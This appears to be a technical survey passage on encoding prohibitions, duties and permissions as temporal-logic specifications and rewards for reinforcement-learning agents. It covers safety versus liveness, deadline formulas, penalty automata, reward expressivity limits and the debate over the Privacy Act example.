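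Palasamudram and colleagues work with reachability directly, without rewards. Their algorithm relies on PAC learning being possible once the agent knows a lower bound on the smallest non-zero transition probability. The agent doesn't know such a bound, so the algorithm guesses one. In stage k it assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 1/2ᵏ, and it sets both the tolerance and the failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. Eventually the guess is low enough to be correct, and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. From then on, any near-optimal policy is optimal. In environment B the rarest transition has probability 0.001 and the gap between ferry and bridge is also 0.001, so both conditions hold from stage 10, where 1/2ᵏ is about 0.00098, although the agent has no way of knowing this.

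A stage can be extremely long. The proof relies on a lower bound for the chance that a single run includes the rarest transition,

(μ · pₖ / |A|)^|S|

where μ is the share of random actions and pₖ the current guess. For 20 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.1 and pₖ = 0.001, this is about 10⁻⁹². The published program makes practical adjustments, and Palasamudram and colleagues ran it ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks. Its policies settled at stage 2 in the median benchmark. One of the nine, Zeroconf, is uninformative here, because the best achievable probability is 0 and every policy is therefore optimal. On another, Dining Philosophers, the policy was stable from stage 2, but the calculated bounds on its success began to close only around stage 16. The agent was behaving correctly long before it had evidence that it was.

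The 2026 paper by Palasamudram and colleagues seems unfair in calling Le and colleagues' guarantee weaker on the grounds that its policies only approach the optimum. Le and colleagues' theorem also guarantees exactly optimal policies from some round onwards. Palasamudram and colleagues do add a working implementation and an account of when the policies become optimal, in terms of the environment's probabilities.

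In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications*, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) instead bound *regret*, the accumulated gap between the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula and the probability that the agent's successive policies achieve. An algorithm is regret-free if the average gap tends to zero. Majumdar and colleagues first give such an algorithm for until formulas, then extend it to all of LTL by assuming that the agent knows the minimum transition probability, which lets it work out with high confidence which transitions are possible.

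Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free agent may still use bad policies infinitely often. For example, an agent that breaks a rule in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has only 20 bad episodes in its first million. Its average shortfall tends to zero, but it never stops breaking the rule. The loss would be negligible for a delivery task but might not be for a serious prohibition.

The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* also presents a provably optimal algorithm for LTL. It applies Q-learning to the product of the environment and a limit-deterministic automaton, and uses a form of counterfactual experience to speed up learning. The thesis reports better sample efficiency than existing methods in tests on small problems such as Frozen Lake and an office grid. Yang and colleagues' theorem still applies, so without further assumptions the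 algorithm can't offer a guarantee after a fixed number of samples.

### What the agent must know to certify a norm

For an unlimited prohibition, a certificate after finitely many trials therefore requires outside knowledge, most simply a minimum transition probability. If the merchant knows that any horse that bolts at all does so on at least one trip in a thousand, he can conclude with 95% confidence after 2,995 trips without an incident that a horse never bolts. Physical limits or an engineer's analysis might sometimes supply such a figure, but it is hard to see what would supply one for the behavior of other drivers.

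In a grid game, the programmer has set every probability and can look it up. In the deterministic version of the Travelling Merchant, each action has only one possible result in each state, so a single trial reveals it. A tabular agent can learn a prohibition there without having to distinguish a transition of probability 0 from one of probability ε, which is what makes "never" hard to guarantee in other environments.

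Discounted penalties can also give a finite-sample guarantee, but only for the return. An agent can be within a small tolerance of the best discounted return and still be certain to break the rule eventually.

Maximizing the probability of compliance gives no basis for choosing between policies when a breach is unavoidable. If the merchant must reach the market without ever entering a dangerous square, and the only road crosses one, the best achievable probability is 0. Every policy is then optimal, including one that enters every dangerous square on the map.

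## Prohibitions and obligations as safety and liveness properties

Checking whether an agent has already broken a norm is usually easier than predicting whether it ever will, because the trace so far contains the evidence. Prediction can take more trials than anyone can fix in advance. If a merchant is banned from entering dangerous squares, one step onto such a square proves a breach. But if a traveller must return a borrowed axe and nobody has set a date, no finite trace proves a breach, since the traveller might still return it. A designer can therefore penalise a breach at a definite step only if the breach becomes certain at some step.

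### Two kinds of property

Leslie Lamport distinguished safety from liveness in 1977, in work on proofs about computer programs. Safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave a formal definition of liveness alongside one of safety. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences, so an LTL formula corresponds to the set of traces that satisfy it. Below, x and y are infinite traces, w is a finite trace, and wy is w followed by y.

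- P is a *safety property* if every trace x outside P has a finite beginning w such that wy is outside P for every y.
- P is a *liveness property* if for every finite trace w there is some y such that wy is in P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable step, and nothing afterwards can undo it. There may be no single step at which a liveness property is satisfied, as with □◇at_market, which requires infinitely many visits to the market.

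A finite trace can show that the merchant has broken □¬at_danger, but not that he will always obey it. For the goal ◇at_market, a finite trace can show that he has reached the market but cannot rule out that he will reach it later. No finite trace can settle whether he satisfies the standing rule □(borrow → ◇return), because he may still return what he has borrowed, and he may always borrow again and fail to return it.

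### Splitting a property into two parts

Some properties belong to neither class. One is ¬at_market U at_rock, which combines a safety property (no market before the rock) with a liveness property (reach the rock eventually).

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let C be the set of traces whose every finite beginning has a continuation in P. C is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside C. The intersection of C and L is then P. L is a liveness property because every finite trace w has a continuation in L. If w has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, every continuation of w lies outside C and therefore in L.

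When P is a safety property, C equals P and L contains every trace, so the liveness part adds no constraint. When P is a liveness property, C contains every trace, so the safety part adds no constraint.

A second theorem in the paper is that every property is also the intersection of two *liveness* properties, as long as there are at least two possible states. The ban on felling trees, for instance, is equivalent to the pair of rules "never fell a tree, or eventually stay at home for good" and "never fell a tree, or eventually stay at the market for good". A merchant who has felled a tree can still satisfy either rule, but not both. Such splits can therefore mislead, and what matters for a norm is the class of the whole property, however it is written.

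### Five kinds of norm

Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, classified duties by how their deadlines work. Under a *maintenance* duty, a condition must hold at every step until the deadline, as when a bank's customers must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account. Under an *achievement* duty, the condition must hold at least once before the deadline, as when customers must pay an invoice within 30 days. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues adopted this distinction, added *punctual* duties, which fall due the moment they are triggered, and wrote an LTLf compliance specification for each type of duty, which is a formula true of exactly the traces that don't break the norm.

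The table adds plain prohibitions and duties without a deadline. As before, β is the trigger and α is what the norm requires. The deadline is δ, and each of the three describes a single step.

| Norm | Compliance specification | Class | Shortest evidence of a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | □¬p | safety | one step with p | Never enter a dangerous square. |
| Punctual duty | □(β → α) | safety | one step with β and without α | Unload when bandits attack. |
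| Maintenance duty | □(β → δ R α) | safety | the steps from β to the first one without α, with no δ before it | Stay in quarantine from a positive test until a negative one. |
| Achievement duty with a deadline | □(β → α R ¬δ) | safety | the steps from β to δ, with no α before δ | Get from home to the market before sundown. |
| Achievement duty without a deadline | □(β → ◇α) | liveness | none | Return whatever you borrow. |

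Permissions are missing because nobody can violate one.

Governatori and colleagues count prohibitions as maintenance duties. If the trigger β always holds and the deadline δ never comes, the formula for a maintenance duty, □(β → δ R α), reduces to □α, which is a prohibition when α is ¬p. Terminology varies, however. Neufeld and colleagues called duties of the form □(β → α) maintenance obligations in their 2022 paper, but call them punctual in their later papers.

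### Why a deadline makes the difference

"Reach the market before sundown" is a safety property, although it sounds like a liveness property because it demands that something good happen. If a trace breaks the duty's formula, □(β → α R ¬δ), then β holds at some step i, δ holds at some step j ≥ i, and α is false at every step from i up to but not including j. These facts all concern steps up to j, so the trace up to that step is enough to prove the breach, and no continuation can undo it.

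Without a deadline, this argument has no step j. Any finite trace can continue with α true at every later step, which fulfills the obligation for every past and future occurrence of β. So □(β → ◇α) is a liveness property, provided that α is possible. Alpern and Schneider call such properties "leads-to" and give the example of a system that eventually serves every request.

They also define a narrower class, *absolute liveness*, which separates goals from open-ended duties. A property belongs to this class if at least one trace satisfies it and adding any finite sequence of steps to the start of a satisfying trace never violates it. The goal ◇at_market qualifies because a later visit to the market satisfies it whatever came before. The duty □(borrow → ◇return) doesn't qualify, because a trace in which nobody borrows or returns anything satisfies it, but adding a single loan to the start of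 that trace violates it.

Safety and liveness are defined over every possible continuation, including those that the map rules out. If the merchant is twelve steps from the market with five steps left before sundown, the map already shows that he will be late. But the labels don't establish this until sundown, so the agent receives the penalty only then and has to learn from the values of later states that it made the mistake earlier.

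The 2022 paper by Neufeld and colleagues describes formulas whose only temporal operators are X, □ and ◇ as the "safety fragment" of LTL. This is a slip, since ◇at_market and the open-ended duty both fit that description but are not safety properties. A more reliable test is to rewrite the formula so that negations apply only to atomic propositions. If it then contains no ◇ and no U, it is a safety property. The first four formulas in the table pass this test and the fifth fails. The slip doesn't affect the formulas built by the paper's first algorithm, which are safety properties because they only require the agent to avoid listed bad states. A second algorithm adds lists of mandatory and prohibited actions.

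### Deriving the violation specifications

A violation specification is true of exactly the traces that break the norm, so it is the negation of the compliance specification. Neufeld and colleagues obtain theirs this way. The negation needs only two equivalences, ¬□φ ≡ ◇¬φ and ¬(φ R ψ) ≡ (¬φ U ¬ψ).

For a punctual duty:

¬□(β → α) ≡ ◇¬(β → α) ≡ ◇(β ∧ ¬α)

For a maintenance duty:

¬□(β → δ R α) ≡ ◇(β ∧ ¬(δ R α)) ≡ ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α))

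For an achievement duty with a deadline:

¬□(β → α R ¬δ) ≡ ◇(β ∧ ¬(α R ¬δ)) ≡ ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ))

In words, the last formula means that the trigger occurs at some point and the deadline then arrives before the required act. The published versions omit the inner brackets, which can mislead a programmer. The merchant's deadline formula should read

◇(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown))

If a parser instead groups at_home with ¬at_market, the formula is true whenever the sun sets, and the merchant loses points even if he reached the market at noon.

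Each of the three violation specifications negates a safety property. The result is a liveness property, not another safety property, if a breach is possible, because any finite trace can be extended to include a breach. Once a finite trace satisfies one of these specifications, every continuation does too, which isn't true of most liveness properties. A deterministic automaton can therefore detect the breach at a particular step.

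### Acts at the deadline and after it

Under α R ¬δ, the deadline must not have arrived by the step at which the act takes place, so a merchant who enters the market at the step when the sun sets is too late. The merchant is also too late under the general rules of Governatori and colleagues, because an act ends the duty only from the next step on, so the duty is still in force when the deadline arrives. In their invoice example, they check for a violation on day 31, so a payment on day 30 is in time.

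Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, decide the other way. In their logic, the deadline is the last chance to fulfil the duty, so an act at that step still counts. A designer who prefers this reading can write

□(β → α R (δ → α))

which is false only if δ arrives and α has not happened by then, including at that step. For maintenance duties there is no such disagreement, since δ R α requires α at the deadline step as well.

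The trigger can also produce unintended breaches. If the merchant goes to the market in the morning, returns home and is still there at sundown, he breaks the deadline formula, because being at home triggers the duty again and his earlier visit doesn't count towards it. Every step he spends at home after dark is also a breach, because the trigger and the deadline then hold at the same time. A trigger such as "at home at sunrise" would avoid both results.

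The formulas also don't specify what happens after a missed deadline. Governatori and colleagues contrast an unpaid invoice, which the customer still has to pay, with a wedding cake, which is of no use after the wedding. The release formula fits the cake, but the invoice needs a second formula that keeps the debt in force. If that formula is □(invoice → ◇pay), the pair combines a safety property with a liveness property, much like the until formula above. If it instead sets a second deadline for late payment, the pair is a safety property.

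Such a formula also does not show whether the deadline belongs to a norm. Governatori and colleagues mention a traveller who has to catch the last train to Rome at 22:05. "Board before the train leaves" has the same form as "pay before the month ends", but a traveller who misses the train does not wrong anyone.

Neufeld and colleagues' 2024 paper tests deadlines mainly through a merchant's duty to reach the market before sundown, with a penalty of 50 points. After 5,000 episodes in the small grid game, the agent took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time. This shows that a tabular learner can respond to an achievement duty, but the paper's case studies include no maintenance duty with a deadline.

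### When the agent controls the deadline

If the deadline never arrives, α R ¬δ is true whether or not anybody performs the act. The merchant cannot delay sunset, but many deadlines depend on what people do. Suppose a borrower must return an axe before its owner asks for it. The borrower loses 10 points for the time spent returning it, 5 for avoiding the owner, and 40 for missing the deadline. The best policy is to keep the axe and avoid the owner forever. Raising the penalty to 4,000 points does not change this policy, because the borrower never incurs the penalty.

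Maintenance duties give the agent the opposite incentive, to end the duty early. Someone who must stay in quarantine until they test negative gains by getting a negative result sooner, even by swapping the sample. The formula refers only to the label, so a forged result ends the duty just as a genuine one does, unless the labelling function distinguishes them.

Soldà and colleagues consider the operators *until* and *release* unsuitable for expressing when a duty is in force if its deadline may never arrive. They instead use a *repeater*, an extra proposition that carries the duty from each step to the next until a stopping condition holds. This allows a duty to be cancelled midway, but it doesn't remove the borrower's incentive, because an achievement duty in their approach also produces a violation only when the deadline comes.

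The simplest remedy is a deadline that the agent can't influence. "Before the owner asks or thirty days have passed, whichever comes first" is

□(borrow → return R ¬(asked ∨ day_30))

and avoiding the owner then gains the borrower at most thirty days.

### Where the penalty falls

For a safety norm, the designer can deduct points when the automaton for the violation specification reaches its accepting state. The automaton can't leave that state, so it wouldn't register a second breach. Neufeld and colleagues therefore redirect the transition to the initial state for punctual and achievement duties, and to the state before the breach for maintenance duties. Under a maintenance duty, somebody who leaves quarantine for three days then loses points on each day.

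The rule for maintenance duties fails at both the start and the end of the period. The smallest automaton for the quarantine duty has one state for "free", one for "must stay in quarantine" and the trap state.

- A person tests positive while outside quarantine. This is an immediate breach from "free", so the automaton stays in "free". After one penalty, the person can remain outside at no further cost unless another positive test follows.
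- A person is outside quarantine on the day of the negative test. This is a breach from "must stay in quarantine", so the automaton stays there. The penalties continue after the duty has ended, until the person has another negative test while in quarantine.

A designer could correct both errors by moving the automaton to the state it would have reached if the person had complied at that step.

An open-ended duty has no step at which a breach becomes certain, so the designer can only encourage the agent to fulfil it. Each way of doing so changes the norm somewhat:

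- A reward of 10 points for each return also makes borrowing attractive, since every loan creates a chance to earn the reward.
- A charge of 1 point for each step of an outstanding loan penalises delay, which the duty allows. With a discount factor of 0.9, the charges for a loan that never ends add up to only 10 points, so a borrower who would lose 15 by returning the axe keeps it.
- The schemes for Büchi automata described earlier reward the agent for repeatedly owing nothing, but they match the formula only when their parameters are close enough to 1.

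The alternative is to add a deadline, which need not be a date. For example, "Return the axe before it is beyond repair" stays close to the original duty but has a definite point at which it is violated.

### When the episode ends first

Most experiments train on episodes of limited length and interpret formulas over finite traces. The end of the episode then becomes the deadline for the return required by □(borrow → ◇return).

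It is easy to penalise the wrong step here. Negating the formula gives ◇(borrow ∧ □¬return), which Neufeld and colleagues do not list among their violation specifications. A restraining bolt applies each formula to the trace so far, and this one is true whenever a loan is outstanding. The borrower therefore loses 40 points at every step until it returns the axe, although no breach has occurred. The result is worse if the automaton also resets to its initial state after each penalty. The borrower then loses 40 points on taking the axe, and the automaton no longer registers the loan, so the penalty is the same whether or not the borrower returns the axe.

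The operator *Last* doesn't help, because every partial trace has a last step. The labelling function has to supply a proposition such as episode_over, which serves as δ in the ordinary deadline formula. The penalty then comes at the right step, but discounting may make it too small to matter. For a loan on the first step of a 200-step episode, a final penalty of 40 points is worth about 5.4 points at the time of borrowing if γ is 0.99, and less than a millionth of a point if γ is 0.9.

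Ending the episode early has the opposite effect on duties that have their own deadlines. Suppose the merchant borrows an axe five steps before the episode ends, the deadline for returning it is ten steps away, and he keeps it. The deadline never arrives within the trace, so he has not broken "return it before the deadline". But he has broken "return it eventually", which is normally more lenient. Treating the last label as if it repeated forever, as Alpern and Schneider do for programs that stop, gives the same two verdicts. The designer can avoid this for duties with deadlines by continuing each episode until every pending deadline has passed, but an open-ended duty has no such stopping point.

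## Permissions, exceptions and the dispute over norms in temporal logic

Duties and prohibitions can be written as compliance specifications because some traces break them, but no trace breaks a permission. An LTL formula describes single traces, so it is hard to see how it could express that a visitor may enter a park. This difficulty led to a dispute over whether temporal logic can represent norms at all.

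### Why no trace breaks a permission

If no trace violates a permission, the property it defines is the set of all traces. That set is trivially a safety property, because there are no violations to detect from a finite prefix, and trivially a liveness property, because every finite trace has a continuation in the set. Every permission, including "you may enter the park" and "you may keep a cat", would become the same formula, *true*. A permission is therefore neither a safety property nor a liveness property in any informative sense.

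A permission concerns the options open to the visitor, so checking it requires looking at many traces together. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) works with *hyperproperties*, which are sets of sets of traces. Each of these sets stands for a system that a security policy allows and fixes which runs must be possible in that system. A permission to enter can similarly be written as a requirement that the lawful runs include at least one in which the visitor enters.

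Branching-time logics can state that a certain run exists, as *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) points out, whereas LTL describes correct behaviour as a set of sequences. But "there is a run in which the visitor enters" is true of any park with an unlocked gate, even one with a "no entry" sign. To express permission, the run has to be lawful, so somebody must first work out which runs are lawful.

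A visitor can't violate a permission to enter the park, but the designer of the rewards can fail to respect it. A designer who deducts 40 points for entering treats entry as an offence, even if the park's rules allow it.

### Silence and explicit exceptions

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) illustrates weak and strong permission with a set of rules about pets. One rule expressly allows people to have cats or not, and no rule deals with bobcats, so cats are strongly permitted and bobcats only weakly. If a new rule later bans all pets, keeping a bobcat becomes an offence, while the clause on cats can survive as an exception.

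A weak permission to do α is the absence of an obligation not to do it, written ¬O(¬α). Strong permission cannot be defined this way because somebody has to issue it. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) nevertheless derives a weak permission from every strong one. According to *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012), strong permissions in law mostly state exceptions.

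LTL has no way for one formula to suspend another. A trace that must satisfy □¬(extract ∧ at_tree) must satisfy it whatever other formulas the designer adds. The exception therefore has to go into the condition of the ban. In their 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues replace a general duty O(p) and a strong permission P(¬p|q) with the single duty O(p|¬q). For the merchant, who may take wood only while carrying none, the ban becomes

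□¬(extract ∧ at_tree ∧ has_wood)

The same step settles a conflict between two duties. If O(p|q) outranks O(¬p|r), the weaker one becomes O(¬p | r ∧ ¬q).

Neufeld gives a traffic example with more parts. Drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. Turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. One formula can cover all four rules:

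□(red_light ∧ proceed → turn_right ∧ ¬object_within_1m)

The combined formula classifies every trace correctly, but it no longer shows which part was the ban and which the exception. If the city suspends the exception at night, the designer has to find the right place to add "∧ ¬night". Alternatively, the designer can leave the ban unchanged and offset its penalty with a reward whenever the exception applies, which is a matter of penalty design.

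### Permitted choices that no reward can match

Permissions often leave an agent several acceptable ways to act. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, call this a *set of acceptable policies*. The set can contain any deterministic policies, which fix one action for each state. Abel and colleagues prove that for some sets, no Markov reward function makes every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse.

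Suppose the merchant's road has two toll gates, and the law requires him to pay at exactly one, whichever he likes. Let x be the change in his return from paying at the first gate, and y the change from paying at the second.

| First gate | Second gate | Lawful | Return, compared with never paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | drive on | yes | x |
| drive on | pay | yes | y |
| drive on | drive on | no | 0 |
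| pay | pay | no | x + y |

Both lawful policies must earn more reward than driving through for free, so x and y must be positive. But then x + y is larger than either, and the best policy is to pay twice. No values of x and y avoid this as long as the reward depends only on the current gate and action.

The set has the same structure as an example in Abel and colleagues, where the agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that choose, in each state, from a fixed list of actions allowed in that state. The toll rule fails this condition because whether the merchant may pay at the second gate depends on what he does at the first. "Always move in the same direction", another of Abel and colleagues' examples,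 fails for the same reason.

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. A reward can meet this standard for the rule "pay at one gate at least". With x = y = 1, the three lawful policies have returns of 1, 1 and 2, and the unlawful one has 0. But a merchant who maximises his return will always pay twice, so he never uses his permission to pay only once.

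To test how often a set of policies matches no reward, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these settings, some sets matched no reward. Sets were less likely to match one when their policies differed more from one another. Their polynomial-time algorithm finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. They also prove that a set of policies can match a reward in each of two environments without any single reward working in both. This is a problem for norms, which people usually expect to apply across environments.

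A reward machine solves the toll problem because its state can record whether the merchant paid at the first gate. The machine penalises a second payment in one state and a missing payment in the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) similarly notes that constructing extra state resolves Abel and colleagues' counterexample. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) instead gives the agent several reward signals at once. It proves that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it.

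Extra memory doesn't help a reward express a duty to choose at random. Suppose three people apply to the merchant for one job, and he must give each an equal chance. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out that no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If all three choices are optimal, always playing rock is optimal too. Adding a reward machine turns the problem into a product MDP, which has the same limitation. As with a permission, no single trace breaks this duty, since any applicant can win a fair draw. If the merchant hires repeatedly, a machine could penalise unequal totals, but he could then avoid the penalty by picking each applicant in turn instead of at random.

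### The Privacy Act

The best-known argument against using LTL for norms concerns permissions that depend on other permissions. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, invents a Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
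3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

The Act defines the two kinds of information so that they don't overlap. Let A mean that a company collects personal information, B that it destroys this information unread, C that it has a court order, and D that it collects medical information. Governatori classifies the possible cases as follows, where "weakly compliant" means that the company committed a breach but remedied it.

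| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| C | compliant |
| ¬C, ¬A, ¬D | compliant |
| ¬C, A, B | weakly compliant |
| ¬C, A, ¬B | not compliant |
| ¬C, D | not compliant |

If a case fits more than one row, the worst verdict applies. A company without a court order might collect personal and medical information and then destroy the personal information. Destroying it excuses the company for collecting it but does not make the collection permitted, so the company was not permitted to collect the medical information either.

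Governatori uses □ to translate prohibitions. If permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, P(A) becomes ¬□¬A, which is ◇A. He concedes that this is a doubtful reading of "permitted" but considers it the natural one given that definition. He adds an operator, φ ⊗ ψ, for the defence in Section 2. It is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds then or later. He translates the Act into four formulas.

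| Name | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without a court order, A is forbidden, and B makes good a breach. |
| N2 | C → ◇A | With a court order, A is permitted. |
| N3 | □¬A → □¬D | If A is forbidden, so is D. |
| N4 | ◇A → ◇D | If A is permitted, so is D. |

He then describes a run in which the company never has a court order. At step 1 it collects both kinds of information, and at step 2 it destroys the personal information. The run satisfies all four formulas:

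- N1 is true because B follows A.
- N2 is true because C is false.
- N3 is true because A happens, which makes □¬A false.
- N4 is true because both A and D happen.

So the formulas classify the run as compliant, although the company broke the ban on collecting medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all of them considered it illegal to collect the medical information. He concludes that LTL might not be suitable for modelling norms, but concedes that his example shows only that one particular formalisation fails.

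### Three formulas that sort every run

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame the translation of the norms into temporal logic. The translations of N2 and N4 treat "permitted" as "will eventually happen". Similarly, N3's condition should be that A is forbidden, but its formula requires that A never happens, so one illegal collection of personal information switches off the ban on collecting medical information.

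The four formulas also misjudge simpler cases. A company that has a court order and decides to collect nothing breaks N2. A company that illegally collects personal information, destroys it and leaves medical records alone is weakly compliant under the Act, but it breaks N4. It could satisfy all four formulas by committing the second offence as well.

Alechina and colleagues instead describe the three kinds of run directly.

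| Kind of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | □(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Weakly compliant | ◇(¬C ∧ A) ∧ □(¬C ∧ A → ◇B) ∧ □(¬C → ¬D) |
| Violating | ◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B))) |

Every run satisfies exactly one of these. In a run that isn't violating, the company never collects medical information without a court order, and B follows every unauthorised A. Such a run is weakly compliant if it contains an unauthorised A and fully compliant if it doesn't. Governatori's run contains ¬C ∧ D at step 1, so it is violating, as the lawyers said.

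The formulas have a weakness as a source of rewards, which Alechina and colleagues partly acknowledge. ◇B sets no deadline, so no finite trace proves that the company has failed to destroy the information. They note that real rules would set a time limit, and that "not read until destroyed" (¬read U destroyed) would capture the defence better than B. Under that version, reading the information is a breach at a definite step.

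Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply. He accepted that one could collect all the lawful runs and write formulas to fit them, but considered this useless because people would first have to work out which norms hold and when. The reply's formulas depend on such work because they contain nothing that corresponds to "permitted". Alechina and colleagues worked out that only a court order permits collecting personal information, so only a court order permits collecting medical information. They then put C, the court order, in both places.

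Suppose parliament adds the person's consent, E, as a second ground for collecting personal information. In a logic of norms, it is enough to add the rule "if E, then A is permitted", because Section 3 extends the permission to medical information. With the temporal formulas, somebody has to repeat the reasoning and replace C with C ∨ E throughout. Neufeld suggests that the two sides mean different things by "representing a norm". Governatori wants the formula to express the rule, while Alechina and colleagues want it to pick out the behaviour that doesn't break the rule.

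Governatori shows that the paradox also arises in standard deontic logic, even though that logic was designed for norms. There, an act is permitted if it happens in at least one legal situation. Once the company has compensated for a breach, the situation is legal in a sense, so the breach counts as permitted, and permission to collect medical information follows. The earlier test for permission, that some lawful run includes the act, therefore works only if "lawful" means fully compliant.

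### Explicit and implicit representation

Neufeld and colleagues' 2022 paper distinguishes two aims, *explicit* and *implicit* representation. An explicit representation would be an LTL operator, written here as Ob(p, q), that directly expresses that p is obligatory when q holds and is true of exactly the traces that comply with the duty. An implicit representation is a compliance specification such as □(q → p), which describes the complying traces without expressing the duty itself.

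They argue that explicit representation is impossible:

1. Assume that some trace σ complies with O(p|q). Then σ satisfies Ob(p, q).
2. Since Ob(p, q) directly expresses the duty, ¬Ob(p, q) must express that p is not obligatory when q holds. That is a permission.
3. No trace can violate a permission, so σ complies with this one too, and therefore satisfies ¬Ob(p, q).
4. So σ satisfies a formula and its negation, which is a contradiction.

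Step 3 needs an assumption that the paper doesn't state. The disputed claim equates compliance with truth only for obligations, but step 3 does the same for a *negated* obligation. No contradiction follows without that extension, because □(q → p) is true of exactly the complying traces, and its negation, ◇(q ∧ ¬p), means only that the obligation was violated at some point. If the extension is granted, the result follows almost immediately. Every trace complies with a permission, so ¬Ob(p, q) would be true of every trace and Ob(p, q) of none.

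The premise that every trace complies with a negated obligation is questionable. If drivers don't have to stop at a certain corner, it is odd to say that a driver complies with that fact. "You don't have to stop here" is a claim about the rules, and its truth doesn't depend on what any driver does.

The paper's conclusion still holds on this view, for a simpler reason. A duty stays in force when somebody breaks it, so a formula that expresses the duty's existence must be true of runs that break it. A formula for compliance must be false of those runs, so if a breach is possible, no single formula can express both the duty's existence and compliance with it.

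### Generating the formula by program

Implicit representation leaves open who works out the formula, and Neufeld and colleagues have a program do it. The designer writes the norms in *defeasible deontic logic*, a rule-based logic in which stronger rules can override weaker ones, so exceptions can stay separate from the bans they limit. A theorem prover for this logic derives what is obligatory from a given set of facts.

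The program goes through every subset Γ of the atomic propositions AP:

1. It treats the propositions in Γ as facts.
2. It asks the prover what is obligatory in that case.
3. If something is obligatory but the prover can't establish that it is the case, the program adds Γ to a list of bad states.

The output is a formula that forbids every state on the list:

Φ = the conjunction, over all bad Γ, of □¬(conjunction of the propositions in Γ)

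The Privacy Act makes a good test if one leaves out the defence in Section 2. The three remaining propositions, A, C and D, have eight subsets. The four that contain C, the court order, are lawful because the order permits A and that permission extends to D. The empty set is also lawful, while {A}, {D} and {A, D} are unlawful.

The formula as printed goes wrong at this point, because it lists only the propositions that are true in a bad state. For {A} it gives □¬A, which also forbids {A, C}, although the prover has just cleared collection with a court order. The remedy is to list the false propositions as well, so that {A} gives □¬(A ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D). With this correction, the three bad states together give

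□(¬C → ¬A ∧ ¬D)

which is equivalent to Alechina and colleagues' formula for full compliance. A program can therefore do much of the reasoning that Governatori thought people would have to do first. If parliament allows collection by consent, the designer adds one rule and a proposition for consent, then runs the program again.

The method also handles rules that define terms. In Neufeld's example, a building must save electricity when a room is empty, and having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The program returns □¬(on ∧ empty), which uses only propositions that the labelling function outputs.

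The program makes one query for each subset of the propositions, so |AP| propositions require 2^|AP| queries. The 2022 version of the merchant game has 29 labels, mostly for what is on the current square and its neighbours, which makes about 537 million queries. Each query takes time proportional to the size of the rule set, and the program has to run only once, before training. Neufeld suggests leaving out propositions that don't occur in the norms. Three relevant propositions would then need only eight queries, but a traffic code that refers to 40 would still need over a trillion.

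Norms about actions need a second algorithm, because the labels in this version of the game describe only states. The algorithm represents each action by the labels before and after it, so felling a tree becomes a step from at_tree to at_wood. This can forbid too much. If wood already lies on the square next to a tree, a merchant carrying wood is forbidden to walk there from the tree, because the labels change as they would if he felled the tree. The action labels in the group's later work avoid this problem.

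Neufeld and colleagues tried the formulas on the small merchant grid, including the exception that lets him take wood while he has none. No agent learned from the formulas because the tool they planned to use wasn't ready. Instead, they picked by hand the best path that obeyed the formulas. On that path, the merchant takes one piece of wood, as the exception allows. The path matched the behaviour of a separate system that consults the deontic logic while the agent runs. In an easier variant, which banned only picking up wood, the merchant still felled further trees and left the wood on the ground, because felling alone earned points.

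### Keeping the reasoning outside the formula

LTL can sort traces into compliant and violating ones, which is all an automaton needs to issue penalties. LTL doesn't derive which norms are in force. A person or program has to do that before compilation, or a separate reasoner has to do it while the agent acts.

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, including Governatori, choose the latter in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026). In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a 3 × 3 grid whose centre cell is off limits. A green sign permits entry, and this rule outranks the ban. A program applies the rules in defeasible deontic logic during the run, and the planner drops any move that it predicts would be illegal. This robot kept the cube out of illegal cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as a robot without the legal rules. Many of its breaches came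 from errors in predicting where the cube would end up, and adding a safety margin around the forbidden area raised the figure to 88.7%.

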